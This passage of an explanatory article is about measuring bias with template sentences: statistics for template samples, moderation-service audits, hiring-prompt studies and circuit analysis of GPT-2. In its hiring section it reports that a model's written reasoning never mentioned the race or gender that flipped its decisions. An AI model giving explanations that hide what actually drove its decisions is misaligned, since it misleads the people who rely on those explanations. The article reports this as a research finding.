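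Effects this small are detectable only because there are so many templates. For Perplexity's model, the average difference across 70 decisions was 0.080, with a 95% interval from 0.041 to 0.120. This implies that the differences have a standard deviation of about 0.17 across decisions. With only five decisions, the interval would have been about −0.13 to 0.29. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about a third of the decisions favor men, even though the average clearly favors women.

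### Resampling whole templates

A tester can also estimate the uncertainty without fitting a model, using a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw as many templates as the probe has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the sentences made from each template together.
3. Recalculate the average effect.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

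The second step matters most because drawing individual sentences would treat near-copies as independent evidence. Havinga therefore resampled whole templates when analyzing the BBQ questions about stereotypes.

The bootstrap needs more than a few templates. For the five restaurant templates, it gives an interval from −0.14 to 0.62, much narrower than the −0.37 to 0.85 from the t distribution. Havinga warns that such intervals are too narrow when the number of units is small. With five templates, the t interval is safer to report.

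Havinga also used a sign-flip test, which reverses the signs of the template averages in different combinations and counts how often the overall average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Five templates allow only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, which occurs when all five averages have the same sign. The test therefore needs at least six templates to reach the usual 0.05 level.

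### Predicting held-out templates

A more direct check is to predict results that played no part in the estimate. The tester sets some templates aside, estimates the effect from the rest, writes down the expected change, and only then scores the held-out templates. When there are too few templates to spare, the tester can leave out one at a time and predict it from the others:

| Held-out template | Average of the other four | Actual change | Error |
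|---|---|---|---|
| Walked past | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Good | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Bad | 0.33 | −0.1 | −0.43 |
| Not bad | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Friendly but noisy | 0.40 | −0.4 | −0.80 |

The average error, ignoring signs, is 0.49. Predicting no change would give an average error of only 0.44, so the average of 0.24 does not help predict what the swap will do in a new template.

The range for a single new template is also much wider than the range for the average. With these five changes, a 95% prediction interval runs from about −1.3 to 1.7. The sentence about opening on Monday, which the tester left out, had a change of 0.72. That is well inside the interval, but almost any plausible result would be.

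The held-out templates need to be new sentences. Trying new names in the old templates tests only whether the result holds for other names. The psychology paper *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends repeating an experiment with a new but comparable set of materials, and often a larger one.

A finding from one set of materials can fail to hold on new ones. An earlier benchmark found that language models favored minority applicants for charitable aid when rating requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also occurred in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests to five models, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned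 comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but on the original aid materials their results went in the same direction as the benchmark's. Their measurements also tracked disparities of known size that they had planted, which makes it less likely that the test was too weak.

### What hand-written templates represent

The interval for the restaurant templates describes "all templates of this kind", but nobody has listed those templates or drawn five of them at random. At best, the five tested templates represent the sentences that the same tester would have written from the same specification. Even that may be optimistic, because three of the five begin "The food at the [NATIONALITY] restaurant was" and so probably provide less information than three unrelated sentences.

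A mixed-effects model calculates uncertainty as if the templates were a random sample, even if they are not. Yarkoni argues in *The Generalizability Crisis* that the verbal and statistical versions of a claim have to refer to roughly the same set of possible observations. For example, the claim "This classifier favors Italian restaurants" covers far more sentences than a statistic based on five templates written by one author.

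Testers can define the population more clearly by listing the features that might matter, such as the position of the slot and the strength of the opinion, and then writing or drawing a fixed number of templates for each combination. The result then applies to the listed combinations, in the proportions the testers chose. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Simonsohn and two colleagues, proposes a procedure of this type for psychology experiments.

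Researchers can also take templates from a known collection of texts. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) used 98 sentences from hospital discharge summaries and caregiver notes, put eight combinations of race and gender into each, and treated each template as a unit of comparison. If the sentences were drawn at random, the results would apply to sentences in that collection with a slot for race and gender.

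Shrestha and colleagues instead gave more weight to sentences that were more predictable for the language model. This weighting can affect the conclusion. For one trait in RoBERTa-large, they found a significant gender difference in the most predictable sentences but rarely in the others. An unweighted average would mix the two kinds of sentences in whatever proportion the templates produced.

### A million sentences on one plan

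The largest template probe of moderation systems shows that the number of sentences matters little by itself. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built over 1.3 million sentences and scored them with seven systems, all from 2024 or earlier: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3, and Perspective API.

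Fasching and Lelkes built each hateful sentence from "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, and a hostile phrase, as in "All [GROUP] are a drain on the system." Most of the sentences continue with one of 70 endings that encourage hostility or violence. The groups range from Christians and deaf people to college students and Nazis, and many of the terms are slurs. Using every combination produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 per group. (The paper reports 55 hostile phrases, but these totals fit 54.) Fasching and Lelkes also made 318,750 positive sentences and 60,000 neutral ones.

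Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Across the seven systems, sentences about sexual orientation averaged 0.822, while those about interest groups such as animal rights activists averaged 0.500. For 98 of the 125 groups (78%), the standard deviation across systems was above 0.2.

That last figure probably includes more than disagreement between systems. Fasching and Lelkes single out "woke people" as a case of dramatic disagreement, but the seven average scores they give for that group have a standard deviation of only 0.18. The larger figures may therefore also include differences between sentences. Some of the disagreement is also just a difference in scale, since Mistral's service gives high scores to nearly all the hateful sentences. Comparing two groups within each system removes much of that difference:

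| System | Christians | Woke people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

All six systems score the sentences about Christians higher than those about "woke" people, but the difference is more than three times as large for OpenAI's service as for any other. Most definitions of hate speech treat religion, but not being "woke", as a protected characteristic, so the larger difference may reflect OpenAI's policy rather than a fault.

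### Decision boundaries that differ by group

Six of the systems also return a yes-or-no flag. Fasching and Lelkes used logistic regression to estimate each system's boundary, the score at which it starts flagging sentences. Each of the two moderation services had a single boundary for all groups, about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI. For the four language models, the boundary varied by group. Mistral Large's was around 0.4 for Christians and woke people, 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. Claude and GPT-4o had boundaries near zero for some slurs.

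Fasching and Lelkes interpret these differences as possible evidence of bias. But they prompted the models for a flag and a rating from 1 to 10 in the same answer, so a "boundary" shows only how the flag relates to the rating, not a threshold that the model applies to a hidden score. One point on that scale is about 0.11 after conversion to a range from 0 to 1, so the gap between 0.4 and 0.5 is less than one point. Boundaries near zero are even harder to interpret. If a model flags almost every sentence containing a slur, there are too few unflagged sentences to estimate the boundary well. Mistral Large also often refused to rate sentences with pejorative terms, so its results for those groups are incomplete.

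The positive sentences are clearer evidence because the expected result is obvious when they contain no slur. Most systems gave these an average score below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at 0.03. Flagging praise of the Klan may be reasonable, but Mistral's service also averaged more than 0.1 on praise of blind people.

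### What the million sentences establish

The study shows conclusively that the systems can treat otherwise identical sentences very differently, but a few sentences would have been enough to prove that. Using many sentences also gives precise averages for each group, though they are precise only for this study's design.

In every hateful sentence, the group is the subject of a generalization that starts with "all" or "some". The set contains no questions, quotations or insults aimed at one person. A second sentence plan might change the ranking of the groups or the gap between two systems. Fasching and Lelkes can't estimate how much, because a single plan provides no variation between plans to measure, just as a single template can't reveal an interaction. A few dozen sentence plans with 20 phrases each would make that estimate possible with far fewer sentences.

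Fasching and Lelkes tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered. On 1,000 sentences, they ran each of ten prompts ten times on each of the four language models. Agreement within each model was above 0.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences between those models are therefore unlikely to come from the choice of prompt, though this may not hold for other sentences. Fasching and Lelkes acknowledge that their templates can't reproduce coded language, new slang or subtle cultural references. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that they are now comparing the systems' results with human judgments, which could help show which system is closer to what people consider hateful.

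### Variation between training runs

A result may depend on the training run as well as on the templates and fillers. Training the same classifier twice on the same data usually produces two slightly different models, because training uses random numbers. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, studied this with classifiers that had to tell sentences apart by a single name.

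Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base 200 times on 10,000 ten-word sentences, in which one class contained "John" and the other contained "James". They changed only the random seed, which controls the order of the training examples, the parts of the network switched off at each step, and the starting values of the final layer. They kept 100 models, all of which classified every test sentence correctly.

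For each model, they used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each word contributed to a prediction. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation from the other 99 models. The correlation was close to 1, and only the name had high relevance in the explanations.

In a second version, they replaced "James" with a random word, so only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the correlation between their explanations for that class fell to about 0.7. Replacing "John" with another word should change the label in all these models, yet they differ in which words appear to matter without it. The effect of a swap can therefore be stable across training runs even when explanations of individual predictions are not.

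This case is unusually easy because the name is the only evidence for the label. In a sentiment or toxicity classifier, a name is at most a minor clue, so training does much less to make its effect the same every time. Loncour and colleagues found that explanations were less stable for a classifier that separates news from opinion articles than for one that separates astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts, but they did not measure filler effects in either.

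Whether a tester needs several training runs depends on the question. Someone auditing a service already in use needs to test only the deployed model, because its quirks are part of what users experience. Someone who claims that a type of model or a training dataset causes a bias should train several models with different seeds and treat the runs, like the templates, as a sample. If the average effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single run leaves an uncertainty of 0.1 however many templates are used. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 0.03.

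## Whether template results hold for natural text

Writing more templates gives a more precise estimate of a filler's average effect, but only for sentences like the ones the tester wrote. Classifiers are mostly used on natural text, which is usually longer and contains other evidence for the label. That evidence can make a filler's effect on the score smaller. In the invented restaurant example, replacing "Mexican" with "Italian" raises the score of a neutral sentence from 0.58 to 0.74. The same change in log-odds would raise the score of a glowing review only from 0.98 to 0.99.

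The effect can also be larger in natural text. A reviewer may write "Mexican" three times, and a classifier that adds up word weights could count every mention. The word might change a neural network's score only when the review also mentions food poisoning, a combination that none of the templates included.

Some templates also produce text unlike anything in the training data, which may be true of phrases such as "a White cartoonist". An average over templates usually weights them equally, although people may write one kind of sentence a thousand times as often as another.

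### Word prediction in templates and in Wikipedia sentences

The broadest comparison of templates and natural text tested factual knowledge. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) asked 16 language models to fill in missing words in four datasets of template sentences and six of natural sentences. All were BERT or related models, with at most 355 million parameters. Two collections, Google-RE and T-REx, come in both forms. For example, one question is "Tasos Neroutsos (born ___)" as a template and "Neroutsos was born in Athens in ___ to a wealthy family" in natural text.

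The models did much better on the natural versions than on the templates. Their first answer was right 9.4% of the time on average for Google-RE's natural sentences and 2.5% for its templates. For T-REx, the figures were 21% and 11%. All 16 models also had higher perplexity on Google-RE's templates, meaning they were worse at predicting the words of those sentences.

This doesn't prove that template tests underestimate what a model has learned, because the natural sentences are longer and may contain clues to the answer. They also come from Wikipedia, which was part of the training data for BERT and the other general-purpose models, so those models may have memorized some of the sentences.

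The two kinds of test often ranked the models differently. Bioformer, a model trained on biomedical text, came 7th on Google-RE's natural sentences and 15th on its templates. But it answered only about six of the 6,110 template questions correctly, so its exact rank there means little. The rankings agreed at the top. BERT-large came first on both versions of both collections, and PubMedBERT led on every biomedical dataset.

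Shaier and colleagues also noticed that models tended to repeat the same answer when only the name in a template changed. In those cases, the fixed words may have influenced the answer more than the name did.

These results apply only indirectly to classifiers. A word-prediction test measures whether a model supplies the right fact, while a template probe measures how much an output changes when one filler replaces another. A model could predict the wrong word in every template, yet changing the filler could still affect its output as much as it does in natural text. Checking whether the effects match requires running the same classifier on both templates and natural text.

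### The same classifiers on templates and on real comments

Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw tested the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model on both the 77,000 template sentences and 1.8 million comments from online forums. Human raters had labeled all the comments for toxicity and, for 450,000 of them, had also noted which groups the writer mentioned. These notes include references that a list of identity terms would miss, such as "people who do not believe in any god".

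Both versions showed more bias on the real comments than on the templates, and the results varied more between groups. But the template tests had identified broadly the same worst-affected groups.

The templates were a less reliable guide to whether the repair had worked. Version 6 scored much better than version 1 on the template sentences, and also did better for most groups on real comments of fewer than 100 characters, but the two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths. The developers had added most of the extra training text at short lengths, where the imbalance in the data was greatest, and template sentences are also short. Longer comments had shown less bias from the start, leaving less room for improvement.

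Comments about different groups also differ in other ways. *Lost in Moderation*, an audit by Hartmann and colleagues, avoided this problem by making the same word swaps in templates and in real posts. It compared terms for marginalized and dominant groups using 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain, a collection of human-written posts labeled for hate speech. The researchers ran the pairs through five commercial moderation services in 2024.

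Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in both the templates and the real posts for all five services. The average effects varied more in the real posts, where the surrounding words differ more. Small samples also added to the variation. About 85% of the HateXplain sentences with neutral terms for marginalized groups were labeled as hate speech, so few non-hateful ones were left to test.

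Other words in the text did mask some effects. Amazon's service had the strongest overall bias, which was against terms for Muslims and Jews. This bias disappeared in hateful text, probably because the scores were already near their upper limit, as Hartmann and colleagues explain.

Google's service had the opposite problem. It ranked HateXplain posts about Muslims badly, with a pinned AUC of 0.42, worse than random scores would give. Yet swapping the terms for Muslims had no large effect. Related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible, though the team could not confirm this. A tester who tried only the word "Muslim" would probably have missed the problem.

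### Selecting real texts by the words they contain

A tester can also leave the texts unchanged and compare those that mention one group with those that mention another. Sobhani and Delany (2024), in *Towards Fairer NLP Models*, did this for gender with several classifiers based on BERT:

1. They set aside a fifth of each dataset before training the classifier.
2. They searched each sentence in that fifth for gendered words in certain grammatical positions. They looked first at the subject ("my mother"), then at phrases such as "her choice".
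3. They labeled each text with the gender that most of its sentences pointed to, and left out texts with no match.
4. They compared the classifier's accuracy on texts about women and texts about men, separately for each class.

For a class c, the gap is

gap(c) = (share of class c correctly labeled, women) − (share of class c correctly labeled, men).

On five of the six datasets where the gender was already known, at least 94% of the search's labels were right. On Jigsaw's comments, 82% of its labels were right overall, but only 72% of its male labels were. The search also can't recognize names and covers only two genders.

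For three hate speech datasets, Sobhani and Delany also measured accuracy on 1,480 template sentences. Accuracy in this table is an average over the two classes:

| Dataset | Accuracy on real texts (%) | Accuracy on templates (%) | Gap, offensive (points) | Gap, non-offensive (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 tweets, some racist or sexist | 82.7 | 68.6 | +9.3 | −8.6 |
| 24,000 tweets, mostly offensive | 93.0 | 73.0 | +2.0 | −8.3 |
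| 35,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit and hate sites | 80.8 | 78.5 | +3.3 | −10.9 |

All three classifiers were more likely to label a text offensive if it was about a woman, so they caught more of the offensive texts about women but also mislabeled more of the harmless ones.

Sobhani and Delany conclude from the lower accuracy on templates that those sentences don't reflect what the datasets contain. But the real test texts came from the same source as the training data, which makes them an unusually easy test. The paper also doesn't report a gender gap for the templates, so readers can't tell from the accuracy figures whether templates would have given the wrong gap.

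The main drawback of this method is that the comparison is no longer an experiment, since tweets about women may also differ from tweets about men in topic, length or tone. However, when the researchers added gender-swapped copies of the gendered training texts and retrained, the gaps for the first dataset shrank from 9.3 to 3.9 points and from −8.6 to −6.0, with almost no change in accuracy. Gendered words therefore probably caused part of the original gaps.

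### Auditing moderation services on existing datasets

Researchers who can't see a service's training data can still run it on published collections of labeled text. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) tested five services on seven datasets. They looked only at texts that the services should have allowed, and calculated a ratio for each group:

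ratio(g) = FPR(g) / FPR of the whole dataset.

A ratio of 2 means that the service wrongly flags texts about the group twice as often as texts in general.

One of the seven datasets was Jigsaw's template set. On those sentences, OpenAI's moderation service had a ratio of 0 for six of the nine groups, 0.1 for non-Christian religions, 1.83 for straight people and 3.59 for LGBT people. When the team pooled the templates with three collections of real comments and posts, the ratio for non-Christian religions was 2.19, meaning that the service wrongly flagged texts about these religions roughly twice as often as average. The templates alone would have made the service seem unusually lenient toward such texts. However, templates supply about a fifth of the pool's texts about non-Christian religions, so 2.19 is not a figure for natural text alone.

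Proebsting and colleagues point out that OpenAI had trained the service on similar template sentences, which may explain the low ratios. The content of the real comments probably matters too. The team read 50 texts from the pool that were wrongly flagged according to the dataset's labels. Of these, 42 were about politics and 17 about religion. But 23 contained biased statements about a named group, so some of the flags may have been reasonable and the labels wrong.

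Doubtful labels are a common problem with natural text. Hartmann and colleagues had two team members review about 2,000 apparent errors on HateXplain and a partly machine-written dataset. The reviewers disagreed with the label or were unsure in 11% to 24% of the false positives and 19% to 30% of the false negatives, depending on the service.

For longer texts, Proebsting and colleagues used summaries of films and television episodes and labeled them by age rating, counting a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or lower. Using ratings saved the cost of hiring annotators and reflected a widely used standard. In a set made up mostly of these summaries, a Claude model with moderation instructions wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. Many of the wrongly flagged texts described violence. The researchers say they can't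 attribute the difference to the group alone, because the stories also differ in content.

Results also depend heavily on which natural texts the tester uses. In the *Lost in Moderation* audit, Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, a collection published by Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, but 42% of those in HateXplain. It missed 21% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments and 55% of those in a collection that focuses on implied stereotypes. To estimate how often a classifier will err on its comments, a site needs to test the classifier on a sample of them.

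### Rewriting real texts with a trained model

Replacing a pronoun with a name keeps a real comment's context, but some swaps require changing several words. If a text about a woman calls her "she", "the actress" and "his sister", replacing only one of these leaves the others referring to a woman.

Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a language model to make all the changes at once. They first collected PANDA, a set of about 100,000 pairs of texts in which people had rewritten a passage to change someone's age, gender or race. The trained model takes a passage, a word that refers to a person, and the new characteristic. It changes every reference to that person and should leave references to other people unchanged. For example, in a passage about a woman brushing her hair beside a boy, it changed "she" and "her" to "they" and "their" but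 kept "he" for the boy. A tester can run a classifier on the original and rewritten passages and compare its predictions.

Rewriting natural text keeps far more of the original context than a template does, but it gives less control over what changes. In one example from Qian and colleagues, Queen Victoria becomes "King Victor", an unmarried young man who has to live with his mother because of social convention. The grammar is fine, but the history is false and the social rule no longer makes sense. Qian and colleagues accept such changes for research purposes. A tester auditing a classifier for false news should leave out texts changed in this way, because the right label may have changed too.

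Since several words change together, the tester also can't tell which of them changed the score. A rewriting model can make mistakes or add assumptions that weren't in the original text, so someone should read a sample of its output.

### Adding realistic detail to a hiring prompt

Context can affect results even when the text about the person stays the same. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used 111 real information technology résumés and changed the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

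With a short prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. For one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap in interview rates between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude showed this pattern:

| Prompt | Gap between Black and White applicants |
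|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| With Meta's description, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's description, written reasoning before the answer | Not measurable |
| The same, with an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description left gaps of a similar size, which suggests that those phrases don't explain the gaps.

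Readers of the models' explanations would not have noticed the gaps. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The added detail may have made the models more sensitive to names, but it may also have turned more applicants into borderline cases. If a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, a small preference can't change many decisions. In the study, Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. Where a model's probabilities are available, comparing the log-odds of "yes" would help separate the two explanations.

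Real résumés also contain clues to race other than names. In another test, the researchers removed the names and added membership in a college's alumni network. The open models favored applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A tester who changes only the name on a real résumé may leave in a college or club that suggests a different race.

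One result from simple templates did carry over to the résumés. The researchers used short, machine-written scenarios to find the directions in each open model's activations that corresponded to race and gender. Neutralizing those directions while the model read the résumés cut the gaps in its decisions to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. The templates were useful for finding how the models represented race and gender, even though short prompts had revealed almost none of the gaps.

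These prompts are more realistic than the short ones, but they are still artificial. Most had no detailed job description, and Karvonen and Marks cite a large study that included job descriptions and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. The models Karvonen and Marks tested date from 2025 or earlier. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) used other models and materials and found no significant effect of names on hiring. Realistic detail can create a gap, but it is unclear how often it does so in current models.

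### Using templates and natural text together

Templates are best for locating a suspected cause, and natural text is needed to estimate how often that cause matters. For the restaurant classifier, a tester could combine them like this:

1. **Find a suspect with templates.** Run the swaps in a few dozen varied templates and write down a specific hypothesis, such as "'Mexican' lowers the score in sentences that contain no criticism."
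2. **Draw a random sample of natural text.** It should come from the site that will use the classifier. Suppose 600 of 20,000 reviews describe a restaurant as Mexican.
3. **Make the same swap in those reviews.** Leave out any review that would stop making sense, such as one about an "Italian" restaurant's tacos, and report how many were left out. Suppose 420 reviews remain.
4. **Count the changed labels at the site's own threshold.** If the swap changes 21 of the 420 labels, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 7%.
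5. **Estimate the total.** If the excluded reviews behave like the others, about 30 of the 20,000 reviews get a different label because of the word. That is only 0.15% of all reviews, but it is one in twenty reviews of Mexican restaurants.
6. **Check the original reviews for errors.** Have at least two people label a sample without seeing the classifier's output, then compare error rates for Mexican and other restaurants. This can reveal problems caused by words that the swap didn't touch.

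Excluding reviews is a weakness because the classifier may behave differently on those that mention tacos or salsa. The tester can rewrite some of them by hand, changing the dishes along with the nationality, to see whether the effect is similar.

If the templates and the reviews give different results, the tester can start from the review with the largest effect and delete one sentence at a time, repeating the swap after each deletion. When the effect shrinks sharply, the sentence just deleted probably contributed to it. The tester can turn that sentence into a new template and try it with other fillers and wordings.

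## Explaining a language model's internal workings from one template

A tester who traces an effect to a particular word knows what the model responds to, but not how it produces the response. For example, a language model may complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by picking the name that appears only once, the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, or the name that comes first. All three rules give the same answer, so the answer alone can't show which rule the model follows, if any.

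A model's internal workings can change while its behavior stays much the same. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed the language model Pythia-1b through its training. The model chose correctly between verbs like "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" in 99% of sentence pairs after 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, and in 95% at the end of training. Early on, two components carried most of the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a third component had taken over the main role.

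Researchers who want to know how a model reaches its output therefore measure and change its activations, the numbers it computes along the way.

### Activation patching

Most current language models process text in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from one word's position to another, and small networks called MLPs process each position separately. Activation patching measures how much one of these components contributes to an effect.

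Suppose the invented restaurant classifier is built this way. Its log-odds are 1.05 for "The Italian restaurant opened on Monday" and 0.32 for the same sentence with "Mexican". To test one attention head, a researcher would:

1. Run the classifier on the "Mexican" sentence and save the head's output.
2. Run the classifier on the "Italian" sentence, but replace the head's output with the saved values.
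3. Let the rest of the calculation continue and record the new log-odds.

If the log-odds fall from 1.05 to 0.47, patching this one head has produced 80% of the effect of changing the word itself. In general, if G₁ and G₂ are the outputs for the two sentences and Gₚ is the output for the first sentence after patching, the share is

(G₁ − Gₚ) / (G₁ − G₂).

Template pairs are convenient for this experiment because the two sentences have the same structure. Each activation in one has a counterpart in the other, and the two activations differ only because the filler does. Patching between two unrelated reviews would also carry over differences in topic, length and word order.

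A related technique, called ablation or knockout, removes the information a component carries, often by replacing its output with an average over many sentences. Researchers use it to test a proposed circuit, a subset of components they believe produces a behavior. They knock out everything else and check whether the behavior persists.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit was found using sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, identifies the indirect object, the person who receives something. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they subtracted the model's score for the wrong name (such as "John") from its score for the right one (such as "Mary"). The difference averaged 3.56, which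 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

For patching, they replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". That sentence has the same grammar but no single right answer. They also calculated the averages for their knockouts from sentences of this kind, because an average over the original sentences would still have contained the information that one name appears twice.

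Working backward from the output, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Three of the groups carry out the main steps:

1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-Inhibition Heads steer later heads away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
3. Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The researchers also tested these roles separately. When they patched the S-Inhibition Heads, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John". When they calculated what a Name Mover Head would output if it attended only to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

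Knocking out all the Name Mover Heads at once reduced the difference between the two names by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over the copying. A knockout can therefore understate a component's importance.

### How well the circuit accounts for the behavior

Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three measures:

| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Knock out everything outside the circuit. | The circuit alone kept 87% of the average difference between the names. |
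| Minimality | Check that each head in the circuit matters in at least one test. | Every head contributed at least 1% of the original difference. |
| Completeness | Knock out the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compare the two. | They stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole groups, but a search for the worst set found a gap as large as 87% of the original difference. |

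The poor completeness result means that the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Faithfulness alone would not have revealed this. A simpler circuit, without either the backup heads or the heads that work against the right name, came even closer to the full model's average, but random knockouts easily showed that it was incomplete. The test also left all the MLPs running. The model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 26 heads are not a full explanation even for these templates.

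The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. The team tested this by inserting a short sentence about her, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" again instead gave 0.4%, so adding a sentence does not by itself cause the errors. But the rule "remove every repeated name" cannot explain why the model was still right 77% of the time, since it leaves no name to choose when both are repeated.

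Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits for individual templates probably differ subtly, in ways they don't understand. The difference between the two names varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of about 40%, which they couldn't explain. They thought they had probably found the circuit that was most active across the whole set of sentences.

### Testing the circuit on other prompts

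Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the same circuit on sentences that mention "Mary" two or three times. They again measured the difference between the totals for the right and wrong names:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (original) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
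| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

A perfect explanation would give a ratio of 1. The circuit does much better than the full model because the knockouts block the repetition-detecting heads from every name except the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppresses "John", which happens to be correct, while the full model also detects the repeated "Mary".

When the team searched for new circuits on the longer sentences, they found all the original heads. The connections overlapped by 92% for two mentions of "Mary" and 85% for three. The list of heads therefore generalized to the longer sentences better than the three-step explanation of what they do.

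Later work suggests that the same heads can receive different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into two groups by whether the right name came first or second, and the rest of the wording made little difference. In the similarly small Pythia-160M, the circuits split by wording instead.

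One of GPT-2's Name Mover Heads uses different signals depending on the order of the names. When the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the head receives a signal that seems to mark the second item in a pair. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general clues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

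In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a different task, in which GPT-2 small chooses between a singular and a plural verb. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 test sentences. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many connections within a group but almost none across groups. In one case, patching a circuit that should have encouraged a plural verb made the model favor a singular one. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because nobody can test every template.

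### How much overlap to expect

Circuits found from different samples of prompts can differ even when the prompts come from the same source. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly redrew the data used to find a circuit. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either one. A 50% overlap between the circuits for two templates would therefore be weak evidence that the model processes the templates differently. Wu and colleagues' result is more convincing because they found substantial overlap within each group of templates and almost none between the groups.

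*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the circuits found with different prompts in language models that rate text. For one task in Qwen2.5-7B, circuits found with the original and a reworded instruction overlapped by 75%. Circuits found on two halves of the same data overlapped by 65% to 70%, and random circuits by less than 5%, so rewording the instruction changed the circuit no more than using different data did. When the prompt's field labels changed as well, the overlap was between 39% and 56% in one set of comparisons.

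Circuits for different wordings of a prompt can also have connections in common. *Query Circuits* (2025) compared circuits of about 500 connections each for paraphrases of a single indirect object prompt. All of them shared 66 connections with one another and with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts.

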